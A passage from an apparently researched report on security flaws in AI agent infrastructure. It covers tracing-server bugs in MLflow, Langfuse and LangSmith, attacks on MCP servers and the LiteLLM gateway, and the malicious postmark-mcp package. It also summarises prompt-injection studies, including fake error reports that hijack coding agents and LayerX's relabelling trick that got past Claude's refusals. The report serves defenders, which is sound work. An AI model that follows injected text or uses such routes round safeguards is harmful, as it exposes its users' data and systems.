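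The body that registered the flaw gave it a severity score of 8.1, and the US vulnerability database gave it 7.1 because it judged the loss of confidential data to be smaller. The record is consistent with both views because it uses "trace information" in one sentence and "trace metadata" in the next, and metadata might not include the prompts and replies themselves.

It is also unclear which version fixed the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2657* (2026) gives 3.8.1 as the last affected version but lists no fix. In July, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8147 mlflow* (2026) described missing permission checks on traces in every version before 3.14.0. According to this entry, any user with an account could also change or delete traces. The two records may well describe the same flaw. If so, 3.8.1 was probably the newest version when the first report came in, and administrators who upgraded only to 3.9 were still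 exposed.

According to the later entry, MLflow looked up which permission check to run for each type of request, but nobody had registered checks for the trace requests, so MLflow let them through. Vulners' *CVE-2026-3198* describes the same omission in version 3.9.0 for requests that list information about stored gateway secrets. A safer design refuses any request that has no registered check, so a forgotten check causes an error that a developer will notice instead of an unnoticed leak. More detailed permissions don't solve this problem by themselves. MLflow 3.13.0 introduced role-based access control, but according to Red Hat, traces went unchecked until the next version.

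Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15381* notes that the company's products don't use basic-auth by default and so aren't exploitable in that configuration. Other users can't fix the problem by turning basic-auth off, because without any login system there would be no permissions to enforce.

CVE-2026-2652 was worse in one respect, because the attacker didn't need an account. MLflow used two web frameworks, Flask and FastAPI, but the login check on the FastAPI side covered only one group of addresses (MITRE, *Authentication Bypass in mlflow/mlflow*, 2026). Anyone who could reach the server could submit and cancel jobs, read their results, and add forged traces to an experiment. The flaw affected only servers that ran basic-auth through uvicorn, so every affected administrator had turned on a login and had reason to think it worked.

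Forged traces can mislead the staff who read them. They could also mislead an agent that reads them, as fake error reports did in Tenet's tests. If someone misuses an agent and then deletes its traces, the company loses the evidence it kept for investigating such misuse.

### Running code on the tracing server

The most serious Langfuse flaw was in the worker, the background program that processes incoming traces. OpenTelemetry sends structured data as a flat list of names with dots in them, which the worker expands into nested objects. In JavaScript, objects inherit default values from a shared object called a prototype. The worker didn't reject names that referred to the prototype, so the sender of a trace could change the defaults for the whole program until it restarted. This type of flaw is called prototype pollution.

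Silaghi, of the startup AISafe Labs, showed that in the standard setup with a single worker, anyone with a key for one project could change a default so that the worker stored other projects' new traces as public. People could then read those traces without logging in. The setting that marks a trace as private was correct, but it relied on that default.

Silaghi also found two ways to run programs with the worker's rights. The first required just a project key, but it worked only if the administrator had set up Langfuse to send measurements to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. The second worked without CloudWatch, but the attacker needed both a project key and a project member's login, and had to time several requests correctly.

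Requiring a project key gives little protection on a server that several companies share, because every customer has one. An outsider would first have to steal a key to attack a company's private server.

AISafe Labs reported the flaw on April 11, 2026, and confirmed the fix five days later. The worker now rejects the dangerous names and ignores inherited values when it builds the nested objects. Langfuse credits AISafe Labs on its disclosure page but lists no CVE number for this flaw, although it lists them for some others. A company that finds outdated software by searching for CVE numbers could miss this one. Version 3.167.0, which fixed the leak of model keys, was still vulnerable to this flaw, since Silaghi's attacks worked on 3.167.4.

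### How much should operators record?

Not storing traces is safest, but an operator without them often can't find out what an agent did or why. After an attack like agentjacking, a log of only the command would show that the agent ran an unfamiliar package. The trace would also show which error report contained the suggestion to run it, and the company would need that information to find other agents that had read the same report.

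One option is to record only an outline of each request: the tools the agent called, the times and whether each call succeeded. This leaves very little to steal and is enough to find slow or failing steps. However, it makes a prompt injection hard to investigate, because it omits the injected text, which is the main evidence. MLflow 3.13.0 lets staff filter out minor steps when they view a trace, which makes the trace easier to read but leaves the stored data just as sensitive.

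Another option is to remove secrets before the trace leaves the application, as Miggo Security recommends. This keeps most of the trace useful and should help against nearly every leak described here, including those through the library. It works best for keys and card numbers, which have recognisable formats. Private text is much harder to detect, and a filter that removed all of it would also remove most of what investigators need.

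The filters also have bugs. LangSmith's library has a setting that hides model outputs, but it missed replies streamed in small pieces, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026). Operators who had turned the setting on could still be recording the text they meant to hide. The flaw has a severity score of 5.3 and was fixed in versions 0.5.19 for JavaScript and 0.7.31 for Python. OSV's *CVE-2026-40190* describes a prototype pollution flaw in a function for removing secrets. Operators should check the stored traces to see whether the filter worked.

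Hosting the tracing server locally keeps the traces away from the vendor and its other customers. Putting the server on a private network also keeps most outsiders from using a flaw such as MLflow's login bypass. It would make a token stolen through LangSmith Studio less useful, because the thief would still have to reach the server. But local hosting wouldn't necessarily have stopped the LangSmith header attack, in which the application itself sent the trace out. A company that hosts its own server also has to install the updates. Miggo Security notes that LangChain could protect all its cloud customers at once, while self-hosted servers stayed vulnerable until their administrators upgraded.

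Shortening retention limits how much a thief can take in one visit. If an application produces $r$ traces a day and keeps each for $T$ days, the server holds $rT$ of them. If the company also replaces all its keys every $K$ days, any key in a trace older than that has expired, so the number of traces that could contain a working key is at most:

$$r \times \min(T, K)$$

Suppose an application records 2,000 traces a day and its keys last 30 days. Cutting retention from 90 days to 30 reduces the store from 180,000 traces to 60,000. That protects a lot of private text, but it doesn't reduce the number of traces that could hold a working key, which was already 60,000. Cutting retention to 14 days reduces both numbers to 28,000. But if the company discovers an attack 40 days later, it will have no traces of it left.

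Deleting traces quickly does little against a flaw that leaks them as they arrive, such as the LangSmith header flaw or the Langfuse flaw that made new traces public. It also doesn't protect the model keys stored on the server, which remain there after the traces are deleted.

For most operators, a sensible compromise is to remove recognisable secrets inside the application, keep full traces for a few weeks, and then keep only the outline. Agents that handle medical or financial records may justify a shorter period. The choice is harder for an agent that can move money or change production systems, because its traces are the most dangerous if stolen and the most useful after an incident. Its operator has good reason to keep them longer, but on a separate server where the people and programs that use the agent can't read or delete them.

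## How much of this have attackers used?

Attackers have used agent instrumentation mainly where they could reach it over the internet or through malware on the victim's computer. They have stolen cookies through Chrome's debugging port, broken into an AI gateway (probably through a function for testing MCP servers) and published an MCP server that copied its users' email. The public evidence for the attacks on agentic browsers and the fake error reports so far comes from researchers' tests.

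Press reports use "exploited" for different things, so it helps to sort the evidence into four grades. A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack works in a test. An exposed system found by scanning shows that a possible target exists. An attempted attack recorded by a sensor, often a decoy server set up by researchers (a honeypot), shows that someone tried. Only a confirmed compromise shows that an attacker succeeded against a real user or company.

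| Instrumentation | Highest grade reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Browser debugging and automation interfaces | Confirmed compromise | Cookie theft from Chrome; hijacked browser-testing servers |
| MCP functions open to the internet | Confirmed compromise, by a probable route | Break-in at a LiteLLM gateway |
| MCP servers that users install | Confirmed compromise, with no named victim | The postmark-mcp package |
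| Local tools that a website could reach | Exposed systems | Copies of MCP Inspector on the open internet |
| Privileged browser components | Laboratory demonstration | Comet, Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude's extension |
| Monitoring data that agents read | Laboratory demonstration | Tenet's tests, in which agents at more than 100 real organisations ran a harmless package |
| Tracing servers | Attempted attacks, plus reported thefts with no named victim | MLflow |

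### Browser debugging and automation

Google released App-Bound Encryption, which protects Chrome's cookies, on July 30, 2024. By September 12, SpyCloud, a company that tracks stolen login data, had seen evidence that infostealers could get around it. The developers of nine malware families claimed to have done so. SpyCloud analyzed one of them, an open-source program called Phemedrone, and confirmed that it obtained cookies through the debugging port. The method also worked on macOS and Linux.

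SpyCloud thought the other families probably used the same method but did not examine them. Malware developers' claims alone are weak evidence, because the developers want to impress customers. SpyCloud also gives no number of victims, and although taking a program apart can show what it is able to do, it can't show how often it has succeeded. The best evidence of actual thefts is Google's statement, when it restricted the port in Chrome 136, that it had seen more of them. The malware opened the port itself, so none of this required an AI agent.

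Attackers had abused browser automation on servers even earlier. Selenium Grid runs automated tests in many browsers at once, and Darktrace notes that it has no authentication by default. In a campaign named SeleniumGreed, which began in April 2023, an unknown attacker sent open Selenium servers a request to run a program that installed a cryptominer, which uses the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency. SC Media reports that more than 30,000 Selenium servers were open to such attacks, but this is the number of possible targets, not victims.

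Selenium Grid is supposed to run what it receives, so the attacker did not need a bug. An attacker also would not need one to use the MCP tools that Padilla found offering shell commands without a login.

### The LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to AI models and stores the models' access keys. It can also connect to MCP servers, and it lets users test a server's settings before saving them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the test function accepted complete settings, including the command that starts the server, so anyone with an account could run commands on the gateway's computer. MCP Inspector's proxy had much the same weakness.

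The flaw, CVE-2026-42271, has a CVSS score of 8.7 and affects versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. A second flaw, in the web framework Starlette, could let an attacker use the test function without an account.

Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at one LiteLLM gateway. The attackers copied keys and passwords from the running gateway, used the stored database login to collect more keys, and installed a cryptominer. They also removed other criminals' miners and gave themselves a way to return. Microsoft has high confidence that they got in through the exposed gateway, but it inferred which flaws they used, calling the evidence "consistent with" those flaws. The MCP test function is the likely way in.

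Microsoft also describes break-ins involving RAGFlow, a document-search system, and Kestra, a program for automating workflows. The RAGFlow attackers altered the software to capture new model keys as users entered them. Microsoft does not connect either break-in to MCP.

Honeypot data supports Microsoft's inference about LiteLLM. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers used the same test function to install a cryptocurrency miner on Wiz's honeypots. Their program sent back a valid MCP reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed. Attackers also used another flaw (CVE-2026-59822), which made LiteLLM's MCP gateway accept invalid login tokens.

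Wiz believes attackers also used prompt injection against decoys running agent frameworks such as LangChain and Flowise, in some cases to install a cryptocurrency miner. This would be rare evidence of real attackers using prompt injection to run commands. But Wiz inferred the prompts from the commands that followed rather than capturing them, so the attackers may have run those commands another way.

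### How attackers treat an open MCP server

Between May and July 2026, researchers ran a decoy MCP server with no authentication. A summary on OffSeq reports that about 1,000 sources reached it and 596 of them exchanged MCP messages with it, but only 24 attacked it. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands and read files 255 times, and 19 of them looked for credentials. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, although a few busy attackers could account for much of the rise.

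Someone later used three credentials stolen from the decoy against a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models. The summary does not identify the account's owner, so this may not have harmed an outsider.

The figure of 24 is more informative than 1,000, because most sources that contacted the server did not attack it. Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine. That total includes attacks on AI models as well as MCP servers, so it overstates attacks on MCP. Pillar linked the sessions to a criminal business that found open AI systems and sold access to them.

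### The flaw in nginx-ui

Nginx UI is a web interface for managing nginx, a common web server program. Its MCP support accepted messages at two addresses. NVD's *CVE-2026-33032 Detail* (2026) explains that one address required a login and checked an allowlist, while the other checked only the allowlist. The list was empty by default, and the software treated an empty list as permission for everyone. Anyone who could reach the interface could therefore reconfigure the web server and take control of it.

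Rapid7 (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 and dates the patch to March 15, 2026. The researcher who found the flaw says version 2.3.4 fixed it, but the official record lists 2.3.5 as vulnerable, so Rapid7 advised users to install 2.3.6.

There is less evidence of attacks than the headlines suggest. Recorded Future's *March 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) listed the flaw among 31 that attackers "actively exploited" that month. However, its *April 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) dates the exploitation to April 1 and says honeypots recorded it. Rapid7 relied on Recorded Future when it stated that attacks had begun.

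The security company VulnCheck added the flaw to its private list of exploited vulnerabilities on April 13, according to SC Media, and may have had separate evidence. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also warned of exploitation in *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026). But in *Exploited Vulnerability Exposes Nginx Servers to Hacking*, Kovacs found no public information about the nature of the attacks, so the case belongs with the attempted attacks. Recorded Future cites a scan that found 3,002 Nginx UI servers on the internet, but their versions are unknown, so some may already have had the fix.

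### The postmark-mcp package

The postmark-mcp package was malicious software, not a legitimate server with a flaw. A developer published it on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, using the name of the email service Postmark. The package let agents send email and worked normally through version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 came out on September 17, 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. That version sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer's server.

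Koi discovered the change and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impostor and that the company had no part in it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) recorded it as malicious on September 26.

Koi's estimate of the damage, which it admits is guesswork, is much less certain than its finding about the code. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and treated each as a separate organisation, which gave 300. It then guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 a day.

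The number of organisations may well have been smaller. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Some were probably of clean versions, and one team can download a package many times. Anyone who sent mail through version 1.0.16 had it copied to the attacker, so the case counts as a confirmed compromise even though Koi and Postmark name no victims.

The server added the hidden recipient itself after the agent made an ordinary request to send an email. The model received no hostile instructions, so it could not have prevented the theft by refusing them. Removing the package from npm did not stop the theft, because copies already on users' computers kept working.

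### Attempts against MLflow

MLflow's developers fixed the login bypass in their tracing server (CVE-2026-2652) in February 2026, but the CVE record appeared only on May 15. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* reports that the company began looking for attacks on June 24 and recorded the first on July 20. Over 17 days it logged 352 signals from 129 network addresses, peaking at 67 in one day. CrowdSec could not recognise attacks before it had a detection rule, so its data don't show whether any occurred between February and late June.

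These are attempts rather than break-ins, and some may have come from researchers counting vulnerable servers. The public test for the flaw is a single request for a list of jobs, which a researcher might also send. CrowdSec says 79% of the attempts were aimed at taking over infrastructure and 5% at stealing data, but it does not explain how it worked out the senders' purposes.

There is stronger evidence that attackers have used a different MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-64849, which affects all versions before 3.15.0. The security company watchTowr, quoted by SecurityWeek, says attackers began using it to steal cloud credentials within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. Servers upgraded to 3.14.0 to fix the earlier permission problems were still vulnerable.

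### The US government's catalogue

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It adds a vulnerability only if there is a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on how to reduce the risk (CISA, 2026).

| Flaw or case | Status in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM's MCP test function (CVE-2026-42271) | Listed on June 8, 2026 |
| MLflow flaw used to steal cloud credentials (CVE-2026-64849) | Listed on August 19, 2026 |
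| MLflow login bypass (CVE-2026-2652) | CrowdSec mentions no listing |
| nginx-ui (CVE-2026-33032) | NVD's record showed no listing as of June 10, 2026 |
| postmark-mcp | Ineligible without a CVE number |
| Open Selenium servers and Chrome's debugging port | Ineligible unless someone assigns a CVE number to the weakness |

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that CISA listed a LiteLLM flaw as exploited in June, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) reports an August listing for MLflow. On September 2, CISA added seven more flaws, including some in LiteLLM, Starlette and Kestra, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

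None of these additions concerns MCP Inspector, the Claude Code extensions, mcp-remote, the agentic browsers, LangSmith or Langfuse. These notices cover only a few days of additions, so any of these products could have been listed on another date. A missing entry also doesn't prove that nobody has attacked a product. For example, the postmark-mcp package stole real email but doesn't qualify for a listing.

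### Why the evidence is lopsided

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products. CrowdSec recommends its own firewall in its MLflow report, and Wiz and Koi both end their reports by promoting their products. This gives the companies a reason to choose alarming cases and high estimates, but it doesn't make their findings false, and Postmark and OSV both confirmed Koi's findings. Outsiders can't check some of the evidence because Recorded Future shows certain honeypot findings only to paying customers.

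Honeypots also record only the attacks that can reach them. A decoy server on the internet won't detect a web page contacting a tool on someone's laptop, or a browser extension sending commands to an agent. The lack of recorded attacks on agentic browsers is therefore only weak evidence that none have happened.

Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others. A cryptominer keeps the processor busy and contacts outside servers, so it tends to attract attention. If an attacker makes an agent forward one email, the record may look as if the user sent it. A company that discovers such a theft may prefer not to publicise it.

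CVSS scores rate how severe a flaw is, not whether attackers have used it, so they do not fill these gaps. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that a flaw scoring 9.8 that attackers haven't used can be less dangerous in practice than one scoring 6.5 that ransomware groups use. The nginx-ui flaw scores higher than the LiteLLM flaw, but there is stronger public evidence of harm from the LiteLLM flaw.

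A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity for a given flaw within the next 30 days. Bitsight's *CVE-2026-33032 Details* showed an EPSS score of about 35% for the nginx-ui flaw in May 2026. The score does not estimate the chance that an attacker would break into any particular server.

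## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

The most dependable protections close an entry point, block unauthorized access to it, or leave little for an attacker to steal through it. Confirmation dialogs, banners and detection rules only make an attack harder to carry out or easier to notice. The dependable protections often reduce the agent's usefulness more, because an agent is most useful in the browser where its user is already logged in, which is also the one an attacker most wants to control.

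| What the protection removes | Examples | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry point | Switching a tool off; using a pipe instead of a debugging port | Other entry points, and hostile text that the agent reads | The agent loses the tool, or only one program can connect |
| Strangers' access | Access tokens; an allowlist of exact origins | Attacks through a trusted page or program | Set-up work; older software may stop connecting |
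| The privilege behind the entry point | A separate browser profile; tools that do less; a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach | Harm within the remaining privilege | The agent can't do some tasks |
| The attacker's ease | Dialogs; banners; detection rules | Any attack that gets past them | The user's attention; false alarms |

Closing ports and requiring tokens do little against prompt injection, because the hostile text arrives over a connection the user approved. A fake error report in Sentry reaches a coding agent this way. Taking away the agent's command line would limit the harm, but the agent could no longer run the tests that check its fix.

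Approval dialogs quickly use up the user's attention. In one of Vardanyan's tests, an agent comparing prices in an online shop made 23 tool calls in 205 seconds. If the user had to approve each call, a dialog would appear about every nine seconds. People then approve requests out of habit, which Vardanyan calls "permission overload". Asking only before sensitive actions helps, but the software then has to recognise which actions are sensitive, and LayerX got past Claude's refusals by changing the labels on a page.

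Filters for hostile text are weak in a different way, because an attacker can keep trying. An attack with a 1% success rate will probably succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts.

### What the MCP standard requires

Logins are still optional in the July 2026 version of the MCP standard, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules mainly for servers that have them. The table combines the standard with Model Context Protocol's separate security guidance. Both distinguish between "must" and "should".

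| Subject | What software must do | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests to a server | The server checks the Origin header and refuses invalid ones | The server authenticates every connection |
| Local servers | No further rule | Listen only on localhost; use standard input and output, or restrict access with a token or similar means |
| Access tokens, if a server uses them | The server accepts only tokens issued for it | The client asks only for the permissions it needs |
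| One-click installation of a local server | The client shows the whole command, warns of the danger and waits for approval | The client runs the server in a sandbox |
| Opening a login page | The client rejects dangerous types of address and never opens one through a shell | The client checks addresses against an allowlist, not a list of forbidden ones |

The rule about login pages addresses the kind of flaw found in mcp-remote. The token rule limits where a stolen token can be used, because an MCP server that checks whom a token was meant for will reject one stolen from another service.

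Despite the advice to request few permissions, a client asks for every permission a server lists if the server doesn't specify which ones a request needs. Under the standard, that list should be minimal, but the guidance names publishing all possible permissions as a common mistake. The standard includes this fallback because a general-purpose client can't know what each server's permissions mean, and repeated requests would annoy users.

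The July version of the standard removes sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, issues an identifier called a handle. The client sends the handle back as an ordinary tool argument, which means the handle can end up in a stored trace. Under the guidance, servers therefore must not treat a handle as proof of identity, and they should tie each handle to the user who received it.

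When a client deals with many login services, a malicious one could trick it into handing over a login code that an honest one had issued. Clients must now check the issuer's name whenever a reply includes it, and must not reuse one service's credentials with another. Login services are encouraged but not required to include the name, though a later version will probably require it.

The July version also deprecates dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown program register itself with a login service. The confused-deputy attack in the guidance depends on this feature. Deprecated features stay in the standard for at least twelve months so that existing software keeps working. Affected servers that still support dynamic client registration remain vulnerable unless they properly get consent for each client.

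These changes make logins safer where they exist, but they do nothing for the many servers without one.

### What the software does by default

Many developers rely on their software kit's defaults, which have not always followed the standard's advice. MCP's TypeScript kit left its protection against DNS rebinding off by default, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025). Version 1.23.0 of the Python kit turned the protection on for localhost servers built with its FastMCP component, but GitLab advises developers with custom set-ups to configure it themselves. mcp-go, a kit for the Go language, did not check the Host header until version 0.56.0, according to *CVE-2026-81092* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

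Compatibility is one reason for weak defaults. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) describes an MCP server whose developers added an allowlist of hosts in version 0.25.0, alongside one for origins. Both lists accept every host and origin by default, to avoid "breaking existing setups" when users update. The server prints a warning when it starts, but anyone who ignores it remains unprotected.

### Testing hardened servers

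Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, tested whether small changes to a server's code make attacks fail. They built servers for three jobs: handling email, processing documents, and monitoring cryptocurrency prices with the ability to make transactions. Each job had a baseline server with deliberate mistakes and a hardened version without them. The test system covers six mistakes:

| Developer's mistake | Where the test system looks for it |
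|---|---|
| Putting instructions in a tool's description, such as where to send results | The server's code and descriptions |
| Letting a sensitive input, such as a recipient, take any value | The server's code and descriptions |
| Letting private content pass from one tool to another that sends it out, without checking the destination | The record of a run |
| Letting text in an image influence a later tool call | The record of a run |
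| Keeping no detailed log of sensitive actions | The server's code and descriptions |
| Relying on the agent to choose safe inputs | The server's code and descriptions |

The main experiment tested four OpenAI models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families against poisoned tool descriptions, malicious servers and images with hidden instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the recorded tool calls, rather than the model's own account, linked it to leaked data or an unauthorised action.

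Of 2,579 completed runs, 31.9% ended in a successful attack. Attacks using images succeeded most often (38.7%), followed by those using malicious servers (34.5%) and poisoned descriptions (22.6%). Attacks that combined several tricks succeeded less often (27.3%) than those that used one (36.5%), probably because a longer attack has more steps that can fail.

Hao and Tan then hardened the servers with allowlists, input checks and better logs. This took an average of 27 lines of code per server and reduced the problems found by their code scanner from 29 to zero. A second checker, which also takes into account the purpose of each tool and input, still reported 16 problems, down from 27. Some of the 16 may be false alarms, since 9 of the 21 faults it flagged in an accuracy test were not real.

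Attacks on the running servers gave a less tidy result:

| Job | Attacks that succeeded before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Email | 33.3% | 0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

If each percentage comes from 36 runs, successes rose from three to nine for documents and fell from twelve to none for email. The rise could be chance, but the fall is much harder to explain that way. A clean scan did not guarantee that a server was safe, since half the attacks on the hardened cryptocurrency server still worked.

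A smaller test shows how a good check can stop an attack with little loss to the user. Hao and Tan hid an attacker's destination in an image attached to an email. With the baseline server, the agent sent its message to that destination in all five runs. With the hardened server, the agent still read the image and sent a message every time, but never to the attacker.

The models in these tests are well behind the current ones, so the success rates are out of date. Hao and Tan also wrote both versions of each server, and a real server with years of users would probably be harder to change. The checks don't depend on the model, however, because a server that rejects unapproved recipients does so whichever agent makes the request.

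### Limits outside the model

Before adding limits, a developer needs to know where data can cross from one part of a system to another. Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine its Comet browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, which Trail of Bits published in February 2026, describes how the team divided the system into two trust zones: the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which held the chat and agent sessions.

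The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching browser history carried data between these zones, so the team looked for ways an attacker could misuse them through a web page. In April 2025, the team demonstrated attacks that sent a user's Gmail messages to an outside server after the user asked the assistant to summarize a malicious page.

This map is useful for finding dangerous tools, but it treats Perplexity's servers as a single zone. Four months later, Hacktron sent commands to Comet's extension from a fellowship site, which the extension trusted as much as the chat page. Trail of Bits was testing the AI features, so the site may have been outside its scope. A map that gave each website its own zone would have made that trust easier to see.

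Trail of Bits recommends separating trusted instructions from outside content, testing repeatedly with real attacks, and giving an agent only the permissions it needs. Vardanyan adds that ordinary code between the model and the browser should enforce those permissions. The code applies the same limits even if injected text changes the model's requests.

Vardanyan's design limits what an agent can open, read and do. An agent that copies customer records into Salesforce can open only the customer database and Salesforce. For a recruiting agent on LinkedIn, the code removes the user's private messages from the page description before the model receives it. An agent that only summarises pages has no tools for clicking or typing. The code also blocks clicks on buttons with labels such as "refund" or "delete" unless the user confirms.

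These limits differ in strength. A model can't leak messages it never received, so removing them protects them reliably as long as the filter finds them all. Blocking buttons by label is weaker, because the website's author chooses the labels and may use an unexpected word or an icon. A list of permitted sites doesn't keep out hostile text, since a stranger may have written part of a customer record on a permitted site.

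The evidence for the design is weaker than the argument for it. Vardanyan relies on experience with the commercial agent and on a benchmark in which the agent completed 45 of 53 browser challenges, or about 85%. The best agent that the benchmark's developers tested completed about 50%, and people completed 95.7%. These figures measure ability, not how many attacks the design's limits stop or how many useful tasks they prevent. The same-origin mechanism that Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS is better evidence that a limit in code can leave an agent useful.

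### Where defences are missing

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks on MCP by who can stop them. It divides an MCP system into six layers: the model, the host, the client, the server, the network connection, and the registries and suppliers that distribute servers. For each attack, it names a primary layer, where someone can first prevent the attack, and a secondary layer to contain it if prevention fails.

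They then placed academic and commercial defences on this map. Most protect individual tools, and gaps persist in protecting the host, the network connection and the supply chain. The map shows where defences exist but not how well they work. The researchers assigned attacks to layers by reasoning about who controls what, and did not measure which attacks are common.

The postmark-mcp package shows why the supply chain matters. No login or origin check on that server would have protected its users' email, but a registry that verified publishers' names might have stopped the impostor who published the package from using Postmark's name.

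The gap at the host matters because only the host has information about all the tools an agent is using. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. The post discusses a reader's proposal to label tools that can read private data, take in untrusted content or send data out. The host would then never allow all three kinds of tool in a session that had already taken in untrusted content.

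Such a rule could stop many data thefts without the need to judge whether a text is hostile. But it would also block ordinary work, such as reading a customer's email, looking up the order and replying. The labels would also be only as reliable as whoever wrote them. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes the standard's rule that clients must distrust a server's description of its tools' behaviour unless they trust the server. So a host enforcing the proposal would have to label unfamiliar tools itself.

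### One repair under three set-ups

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why one customer's invoices fail to load on a company's billing page. The page requires a login, and the programmer's browser is also logged in to company mail and a cloud account.

| Set-up | What the agent can do | What it loses | What a successful prompt injection could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live session | Inspect the failed request on the real page, change the code and check the result | Nothing needed for the repair | Billing, mail, the cloud account and every other login in the profile |
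| Separate profile with a test account | Use the real login and billing page with made-up invoices | The customer's data, and perhaps the fault itself | The test account and anything else it can open |
| Isolated browser with a copy of the application | Change and test the page's code | The real login, server and data | The copy and its made-up data |

In the live session, the agent may finish in minutes. It sees that the server returned a date in an unexpected format, corrects the code and reloads the page. But if the customer's invoice contains a prompt injection, the agent reads the injection while it has access to the programmer's mail. Chrome's connection dialog doesn't help, because the programmer has already clicked "Allow".

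The test account's invoices load normally at first because their dates are in the usual format. The programmer has to look at the failing invoice in their own browser and create a test invoice with the same kind of date. The agent can then reproduce the fault and fix it. The company also has to limit the test account's permissions, because an account that can open every customer's records would remove much of the benefit.

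The isolated browser protects the most, but only if the agent's other tools are inside the isolated system too. An agent that runs commands directly on the laptop can still read the programmer's files, even if its browser is isolated or uses a separate profile. Isolation also makes some faults impossible to reproduce. For example, a copy of the billing page won't show a problem in the company's login service.

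The test account seems the best choice for this job. It keeps the mail and cloud account out of the agent's reach and adds only one step for the programmer. If the fault doesn't appear there, the programmer can copy the failed request from their own browser, remove the cookies and personal details, and give the agent only what remains. A live session, preferably in a browser profile logged in to nothing else, makes sense when the fault depends on the programmer's own account.

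Setting up a test account may take longer than a single repair, which explains why programmers asked Google for access to their live sessions. A company that expects many such repairs can create the account once and reuse it, which reduces the setup time per repair. The risk of using a live session doesn't fall with repeated use, because each new task can expose the agent to text from another stranger.
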